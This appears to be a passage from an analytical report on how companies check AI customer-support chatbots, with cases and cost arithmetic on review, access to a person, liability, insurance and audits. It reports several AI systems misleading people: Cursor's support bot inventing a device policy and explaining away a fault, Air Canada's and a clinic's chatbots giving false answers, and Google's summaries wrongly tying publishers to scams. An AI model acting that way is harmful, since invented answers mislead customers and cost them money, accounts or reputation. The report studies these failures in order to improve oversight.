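In April 2025 some users of Cursor, an AI code editor, found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. When one of them emailed support, a bot signing as "Sam" replied that this was expected under a policy limiting each subscription to one device. Cursor had no such policy. The reply spread on Reddit and the forum Hacker News, and several users said they were cancelling. Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, apologised and said a change meant to make sessions more secure might have caused the logouts. The company later began labelling AI replies to support emails.

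Checking this reply against the company's documents would have had a good chance of stopping it, since the one-device limit didn't exist. A reviewer who worked on the product could have spotted the error in seconds, but a temporary reviewer with no policy list might have missed it, because one-device limits are common in software.

The false answer also explained away logouts that may have been caused by a real fault in the product. A customer who believed it would have stopped asking, and the conversation would have counted as resolved. By tracking complaints by subject, the company could have seen reports of logouts rise, whatever the bot was telling people. Users found the error because they could compare their experiences in public, which is much harder for customers asking about their own orders.

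### The Instagram account thefts

An automated support system can do more damage by taking a wrong action than by giving a false answer, as Cursor's bot did. Meta used an AI-assisted tool to help people locked out of their Instagram accounts. In some cases the system sent a password reset link to an email address that had never belonged to the account, and thieves used these links to take over accounts. The thefts began on 17 April 2026, and Meta discovered them 44 days later, on 31 May. They affected 20,225 people, according to the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026).

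Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, attributes the flaw to a bug in separate code that should have checked the address against the account. Meta says the tool itself worked as intended. It calls its Nebraska count an upper limit because some owners may have used the links legitimately. Thieves could not get into accounts with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. In other accounts, they may have been able to read private messages and reach linked accounts.

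If the letter is accurate, the language model may not have made a mistake, and an audit of its answers to customers could have given it a perfect score. The table shows which checks from earlier sections could have found the flaw.

| Check | Could it have found the flaw? | Earliest time |
|---|---|---|
| Testing that the system refuses an unknown address | Yes | Before launch |
| Fixed rule comparing the address with the account | Yes, and it would have blocked each link | Before the first theft |
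| Classifier reading only the conversation | Probably not, since the request could look ordinary | Never |
| Alert on any link sent to an unknown address | Yes | The day of the first theft |
| Random audit of resets | Only if auditors compared the addresses | Days or weeks later, depending on the sample |
| Complaints from owners | Yes, if someone looked for a common cause | Days or weeks later |

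The fixed rule is by far the best of these, and it is essentially what Meta promised to repair before relaunching the tool. But Meta apparently believed it already had such a rule, so a deployer should also have an alert that doesn't rely on the same code. No link should ever go to an unknown address without further proof of ownership, so the alert can go off after a single case instead of waiting for the error rate to rise.

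Meta switched the tool off on the day it discovered the thefts and cancelled the outstanding links. Nearly all the harm therefore came from the time it took to notice. If the thefts were spread evenly, thieves took about 460 accounts a day, and an alert on the first day would have prevented almost 98% of them. (They may well have started slowly, in which case it would have prevented even more.)

A random audit could also have found the problem fairly quickly. If 1% of reset links went to the wrong person, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The auditors would have needed to check each conversation against the account's records.

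Complaints gave poor warning in this case, perhaps because Meta already received so many. In March 2024, 41 state attorneys general had written to the company about a "dramatic and persistent spike" in complaints about account takeovers (Dissent, 2024, *41 State Attorneys General tell Meta to do better*). A few hundred more complaints a day might not have stood out unless someone sorted them by how the thief got into the account.

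### Access to a person

Someone who has lost an account or received a wrong answer may need a person to fix the problem. A company has a reason to provide one, since Gartner's 2026 survey suggests that a bad experience makes most customers less willing to use chatbots. But it can also save money by making its staff hard to reach.

Suppose the shop's million replies make up 250,000 conversations a month, and customers ask for a person in 5% of them. At $5 a contact, those 12,500 requests cost $62,500 and occupy about 13 full-time staff. If the shop hides the option behind several menus and 40% of these customers give up, it saves $25,000 a month. This pays only if a customer who gives up costs the shop less than $5 in future profit, which seems unlikely when they can buy their next boots elsewhere. However, the shop will see the $25,000 in this month's accounts and may never see the lost sales.

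Doctorow (2026) argues in *Californians have the legal right to bypass customer service chatbots* that customer service at the vast majority of large firms isn't meant to serve customers. This claim is probably too strong for companies with competitors, and Klarna's decision to hire people again is some evidence against it. It is more convincing where customers can't easily leave, or where the company keeps the disputed money if customers give up. Samuel Levine, New York City's consumer protection commissioner, alleges that companies "hid behind technology" to ignore complaints and obstruct refunds.

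California has made access to a person a legal right. A law signed on 28 September 2026 requires large businesses to make a good-faith effort to connect customers to a person within 15 minutes of a request, or to schedule an appointment (Newsroom America, *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards*, 2026). The right begins on 1 January 2027, and the appointment can be up to one business day away (Slashdot, *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers*, 2026). The bill, sponsored by a communications workers' union, covered businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and only public prosecutors could enforce it (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 1609 (Zbur)*).

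CalChamber (2026), writing for a coalition of businesses that opposed the bill, warned of significant compliance costs, possibly worse service and higher prices. The cost objection is partly reasonable, because many people may ask for a person out of habit, even to find out where a parcel is. If a fifth of the example shop's conversations included such a request, the cost would rise from $62,500 to $250,000 a month. But part of that cost would come from customers the chatbot had failed. Having to pay $5 whenever its chatbot frustrates someone gives a company a direct reason to improve it, which the company lacks if the customer simply leaves.

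New York City proposed a more flexible rule on 20 October 2026. Sundaram (2026) reports in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* that companies would have to disclose automated service and help customers in a "reasonable and timely manner". The city would presume that a company was breaking the rule if it gave customers no way to reach a person, but the company could try to prove otherwise. Brinsa describes the route to a person as a single step, such as pressing 0, that puts the customer in a queue with an estimated wait. If nobody is available or the queue is unreasonably long, the company could instead offer, for example, a callback or an email address. The city scheduled a public hearing for 19 November.

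The proposed fines run from $525 for a first violation to $3,500 for the third and later ones, on top of repaying customers. The example shop would owe millions for the 5,000 people a month who give up if the city counted each frustrated customer as a violation, but it could pay the fine out of a few days' savings if the city counted the whole system as one violation.

Companies would also have to count, at least once a year, how many automated conversations they resolved without a transfer and how many involved a customer who had used the system in the previous 72 hours. Counting both makes it harder to pass off repeat callers as successes, but still leaves out people who gave up for good. Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* points out that the required logs also wouldn't show whether the person a customer reached had fixed the problem. This matters because an agent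 who can't reverse a charge is little more use than the chatbot to a customer who needs a refund.

Access to a person, like an appeal, corrects only the errors that customers notice, and the Instagram owners could ask for help only after they had lost their accounts. The shop therefore still needs its audits and fixed rules. It can also learn from the customers who do ask for a person by recording how often its agents overturn the software's answers. If agents reverse 5% of the answers about deliveries but 40% of those about returns, someone should look at the instructions for returns.

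## Liability and insurance as incentives to check

The support desk's figures so far include only the shop's own losses. A wrong reply also harms the customer, who may miss a refund, buy the wrong part or spend an evening on the phone. Liability can shift some of that loss to the shop and give it a reason to check more.

### Paying for other people's losses

Suppose an escaped error costs the shop $20, as before, and costs other people an average of $80 (an illustrative figure). The total of $100 is above the $73 at which full review breaks even, so full review would benefit the shop and its customers together. The shop itself would still lose money on full review unless it had to pay for much of the harm to others.

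| Share of outside harm the shop pays | Cost of an escaped error to the shop | Saved per dollar of full review |
|---|---|---|
| None | $20 | 25 cents |
| One-third | $47 | 63 cents |
| Two-thirds | $73 | $1.00 |
| All | $100 | $1.37 |

The shop breaks even when it pays about $53 of the $80, or two-thirds.

This calculation assumes good reviewers and no cheaper check. If reviewers catch only 30% of errors, full review would waste money even if the shop paid for all the harm, because an escaped error would have to cost $169 for review to break even. Full review also wastes money if a classifier can flag replies for review. Reviewers who catch 70% of errors would stop 11,200 by reading the 45,400 flagged replies. Reading the other 954,600 would stop 2,800 more, preventing about $274,000 of harm at a cost of $955,000.

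Even a shop that paid for all the harm from its errors shouldn't read every reply, but it should read more of the doubtful ones. With reviewers who catch 70% of errors, a reading would be worth more than a dollar whenever the chance of an error was above 1.5%, instead of 7.9%. Reading the automated monitor's flags would also become worthwhile. If a late correction prevented half of the remaining harm, reading the average flag would be worth $2.60 instead of 48 cents.

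### How much care the law expects

Someone who sues over a loss often has to show negligence, meaning that the company took less than reasonable care. The best-known formula for reasonable care comes from a dispute about whether to pay a person to be present. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge with nobody aboard broke loose in New York harbour and sank. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is negligent if:

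B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of an accident, and L the loss it would cause. For a support reply, P × L is 2% × $100, or $2, and a review costs only $1, so a shop without full review looks negligent. But that holds only if reviewers catch every error. A review prevents $1.37 of expected harm if reviewers catch 70% of errors, and 59 cents if they catch 30%. Once the shop has a classifier, reading an unflagged reply prevents only about 29 cents of harm. A court that applied the formula carefully would probably expect the shop to run the classifier, which costs a few thousand dollars a month, but not to employ 200 reviewers.

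Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it took too little care. The economist Steven Shavell compared the two rules in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). In his basic model, both lead companies to take the right amount of care, but only strict liability makes them consider how often to do the risky activity. Under negligence, a company that has taken enough care can ignore the harm that remains.

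At the support desk, 8,800 errors a month remain after people read the flagged replies, and they cost customers about $704,000. Under negligence, customers bear that loss if the shop has been careful. Under strict liability, the shop bears it and may decide to send some questions straight to a person. If the shop has to pay the full $100 for each wrong conversation, the error rate at which automation stops being cheaper than a human contact falls from 20% to about 4%.

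### Why most of the harm never comes back

Both rules work as the theory predicts only if injured people file claims. The next table traces the average $80 of outside harm through the steps between a wrong reply and a payment. The shares are invented, but they don't seem extreme.

| Step | Share that gets through | Outside harm the shop still faces |
|---|---|---|
| An error escapes | | $80 |
| The customer notices it | 50% | $40 |
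| The customer thinks a claim is worth the trouble | 20% | $8 |
| The customer can prove that the reply caused the loss | 75% | $6 |
| The shop's terms and warnings don't defeat the claim | 80% | $4.80 |

The shop pays 6% of the outside harm, so each dollar spent on full review returns 32 cents, hardly more than the 25 cents it would return with no liability. Fixing one step isn't enough, since even if every customer who noticed an error made a claim, the shop's liability would be only $24.

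In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. The same answer linked to a page that gave the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two flights, applied for the refund and spent months exchanging emails with the airline. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, 15 months after the chat. If 100 passengers had lost the same amount and only one had sued, the airline would have paid about C$6.50 per passenger.

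Air Canada argued that it couldn't be liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

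Moffatt had unusually good evidence: a screenshot of the chatbot's answer and an employee's written admission that the words were misleading. The airline tried to rely on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy, so a better-prepared company might do better. The decision does not bind other courts. In *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* (2026), the lawyers Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha find the tribunal's reasoning plausible for South Africa, where no reported case has tested the point.

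A consumer association can sue without waiting for an injured customer, which helps when each customer loses too little to bring a case. A German beauty clinic's website chatbot described its two managing directors, "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick", as medical specialists. Neither had completed specialist training, and two of the three titles it gave them don't exist. The association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued, and on 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the clinic not to repeat the claims.

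The court treated the chatbot's answers as the clinic's own conduct, although the clinic had argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that a contractor had built it, and that its source material contained no false statement about the directors' qualifications. As evidence that the clinic controlled the chatbot, the court pointed to how easily the clinic had corrected it after the complaint. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the Canadian and German decisions as early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other text on a website. The Hamm ruling isn't final, since the court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

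Since January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has prevented defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute that the AI caused the loss or that the loss was foreseeable, so a customer who sues still has to prove the claim.

### Google's AI summaries

In a Munich case, AI output harmed two related publishing companies that hadn't asked the AI anything. In January 2026, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, linked the companies to subscription scams. The first source cited was a law firm's article that didn't mention either publisher, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026).

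German courts have long treated a search engine as an intermediary for other people's pages, with a duty to act only after someone reports an obvious violation. On 28 May 2026, Munich Regional Court I held that Google's AI search summaries are Google's own statements (LG München I (2026)), because they answered the question in new wording and made a connection that none of the linked pages contained. The publishers couldn't sue the owners of those pages for something the pages didn't claim. The court issued a preliminary injunction, with fines of up to €250,000 for each future violation, but did not award damages.

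The judges also pointed out that Google could have compared the summary with its sources without contacting anyone. A desk would run the same support check on a draft, and even a simple version might have found that the law firm's article named neither company. But the court did not decide whether a duty to check begins before somebody complains, because the publishers had complained in February and Google still hadn't made the comparison. If higher courts decide that the duty begins with a complaint, companies will have a strong reason to answer complaints quickly and a weaker one to check in advance.

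Google said in June that it would appeal and described the errors as "specific and narrow" (Foo, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*, Reuters, 2026). A Berlin court had treated the summaries as only a new format for search results (*Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format*, The Decoder). The Berlin case concerned trademarks and unfair competition rather than defamation (Grünecker, *AI Search Engines Before German Courts*, 2026), so the two rulings conflict less directly than the headlines suggest.

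Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees German courts converging on liability, citing the Hamm decision and earlier ones in Frankfurt and Hamburg. The Frankfurt court accepted liability only in principle, and dismissed the case because the summary wasn't false. With a Berlin court disagreeing and the Hamm case open to appeal, "converging" seems premature for search summaries. The law looks much more settled for a company whose own chatbot misdescribes its business.

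### Warnings and contracts

A company can also respond to liability by warning people not to trust its AI. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the radio host Mark Walters sued in the US state of Georgia after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist found that this was untrue and didn't publish it. In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT's warnings about errors meant that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position wouldn't have taken the answer as fact. Walters also failed to show negligence or any loss he could recover.

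The German courts gave a similar argument much less weight. In Hamm, the clinic argued that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes, but the judges found no evidence for this and thought many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a person's. In Munich, Google argued that users know they should check the links. The court answered that being able to look something up doesn't excuse a false statement, and that a summary would be much less useful if readers had to check every link. It also noted that nothing in the summary suggested it might be unreliable, which could tempt companies to add a warning and try the argument again.

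A warning costs the shop almost nothing, but following it can take customers a lot of time. If customers spent one minute checking each of the month's million replies, they would spend about 16,700 hours, half the time the shop's reviewers would need to read them all. Customers would also be checking without access to the order system.

Contracts determine who ultimately pays for an error. The Hamm court held the clinic responsible for its contractor's work, so the customer doesn't have to find out who built the chatbot. The clinic may be able to recover the money from the contractor, but software contracts commonly cap what a vendor owes, which can weaken the incentive for the company best placed to fix the problem. Suppose a vendor serves 100 shops and could prevent 1,000 errors a month at each by spending $50,000 a month, and those errors cost the shops a total of $2 million a month. If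 the vendor owes nothing for the errors, it gains from preventing them only if its customers can tell that the chatbot has become more accurate, and most can't without audits. But the shop controls its own instructions and policy articles, so a contract that put every loss on the vendor would leave the shop with little reason to keep them up to date. A better contract would divide liability according to what caused each error, which requires records of the model version, instructions and sources behind each reply.

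### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to most private property, and loss or corruption of data not used for work. Manufacturers can't exclude this liability by contract with the injured person.

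The directive doesn't cover purely financial loss, and neither a privacy violation nor discrimination is enough on its own for a claim. It therefore wouldn't cover Moffatt's fare, a refused refund or harm to the publishers' reputation. At the example shop, it would matter mainly for replies that could injure someone or damage their property, such as the one saying a recalled heater is safe.

Even there the result is uncertain, because EU law distinguishes a defective product from wrong information. In 2021 the EU's highest court considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the writer meant minutes. A reader followed the advice and was hurt, but the court held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive likewise doesn't treat information as a product. A customer with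 a burnt kitchen would have to argue that the chatbot is defective software, not just that its answer was wrong. That argument seems reasonable, since the software's purpose is to answer correctly, but courts have yet to rule on it.

The strict duty falls mainly on the developer. A shop that rents a chatbot isn't normally its manufacturer, though it may become one by selling the system under its own name or substantially modifying it. The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have eased proof in ordinary negligence claims too, but in February 2025 the European Commission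 announced plans to withdraw it.

### What insurers do

Insurance can weaken the incentive that liability creates. If an insurer covers the $5 million heater fires for a flat premium, the shop gains nothing by reading the replies about product safety. An insurer that can see which checks the shop uses can make them a condition of the policy. Even if reviewers catch only 30% of errors, reading the safety replies prevents losses worth 30 times what it costs, so the insurer can easily afford to offer a discount for it.

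An insurer can also learn things a single shop can't. One shop might have a fire every five months, but an insurer covering ten such shops would see about two a month, and could soon compare the shops that read safety replies with those that don't.

But if all ten shops rent the same model, one bad update could produce ten claims in a week. Some insurers have chosen to exclude AI partly because they fear simultaneous losses. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. They apply to general liability policies, which cover injury, property damage and defamation, so the exclusions could remove cover for the heater fire or a false accusation. They make little difference to a wrongly refused refund, which these policies don't normally cover. W. R. Berkley, a US insurer, drafted a broader exclusion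 for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. It applies to any actual or alleged use of AI, so a company might lose cover because an employee used a chatbot to draft one letter.

Other insurers sell cover for AI errors. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. Armilla assesses a model first, and the policy pays for legal claims if the model later performs worse than expected. The company's example is a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. A policy like this doesn't cover errors the insurer expected from the start, so a desk with a steady 2% error rate would still pay for those itself. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, another start-up, combines insurance with a standard for AI agents and independent audits against it. Unlike exclusions alone, these policies give a deployer a reason to measure its error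 rate. It is unknown whether insured companies make fewer mistakes, because there is little public data on premiums, claims and error rates.

### What companies do after a claim

The court records show companies repairing the fault somebody complained about. Air Canada told Moffatt that it had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Google's summary was still similar eight days after the publishers' first letter, but a later version warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. The German clinic switched off its chatbot as soon as the warning letter arrived, then told the model to answer neutrally when asked about specialists and added a filter that suppresses the word.

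The clinic's repair was inexpensive and, according to the judgment, effective, but it made the chatbot less useful. The clinic had advertised that some of its current and former doctors were qualified specialists, and a chatbot that can't use that word can't easily tell a patient which ones. A rule that compared each name with a list of qualifications would have prevented the false answers and kept the true ones, but the injunction gave the clinic no particular reason to prefer it.

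Withdrawing a chatbot is sometimes a good response. If 10% of automated conversations about a subject go wrong, at a total cost of $100 each, the average loss is $10 per conversation, and the shop and its customers are better off when a person answers for $5. If only 2% go wrong, the average loss is $2, and withdrawing the chatbot wastes money. Judging a withdrawal therefore requires the error rate, which none of these companies published.

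Evidence from medicine suggests that liability can also lead to extra precautions of little value. US service members can't sue over negligent treatment in military hospitals, but their families can. Using this difference, *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) found that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. Doctors face much larger claims than support desks do, so the effect may differ in size for support desks. But a shop could similarly pay people to spend five seconds approving each reply so that it can tell a court that a human checked it.

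Fear of a lawsuit may also discourage audits. If a company records a 2% error rate and changes nothing, a claimant can use that record against it, whereas a company that never measured its error rate can plead ignorance. The Hamm judges left little room for that defense, reasoning that the clinic should have anticipated that patients would ask about qualifications and that the chatbot might invent an answer. A court could encourage audits further by treating them as evidence of reasonable care, at least if the company acted on the results.

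We lack a comparison of how much companies check, and how many errors they miss, before and after their liability changes. California's new law may not provide one, because a company that runs the same chatbot in every state would probably change it everywhere or nowhere.

### Fines and mandatory audits

A fine can be larger than the harm, so it can make up for errors that go unpunished. If only 6% of errors are penalized, a fine of about $1,330 for each of those gives the same average incentive as charging $80 for every error. The German fines of up to €250,000 are far larger, but they apply only if a company breaks the court's order. For the original false statements, the clinic had to pay €260 towards the association's costs, plus the costs of the case. A company that expects one cheap warning for each new kind of error has little reason to look for errors beforehand.

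Mandatory audits could penalize errors that customers never notice. A regulator could audit 1,000 of the shop's sent replies each month, estimate the total number of errors from that sample, and charge the shop $80 for each one, though no such scheme exists for chatbots. With 8,800 escaped errors a month, the average charge would be $704,000. A single month's charge could be about $460,000 too high or too low, but the shop would still save an average of $80 for each error it prevented, whether or not the customer would have noticed. The careful readings would cost about $7,000, but agreeing on the $80 charge would be hard.

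Who chooses and pays the auditors also matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. When factories hired their own auditors, the auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, while independent checks found 59%. The researchers then had some auditors assigned at random, paid from a common fund and rechecked. Those auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories they inspected cut their pollution. A vendor that picks and pays the firm that certifies its chatbot is in the same position as the factories that hired their own auditors.

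An audit of 1,000 replies would almost never include the heater error, but an owner whose house burns down because of it will notice and have good reason to sue. Liability therefore works better than audits for rare errors that do serious harm, provided the shop has enough money or insurance to pay. Audits work better for small, frequent errors that customers overlook.
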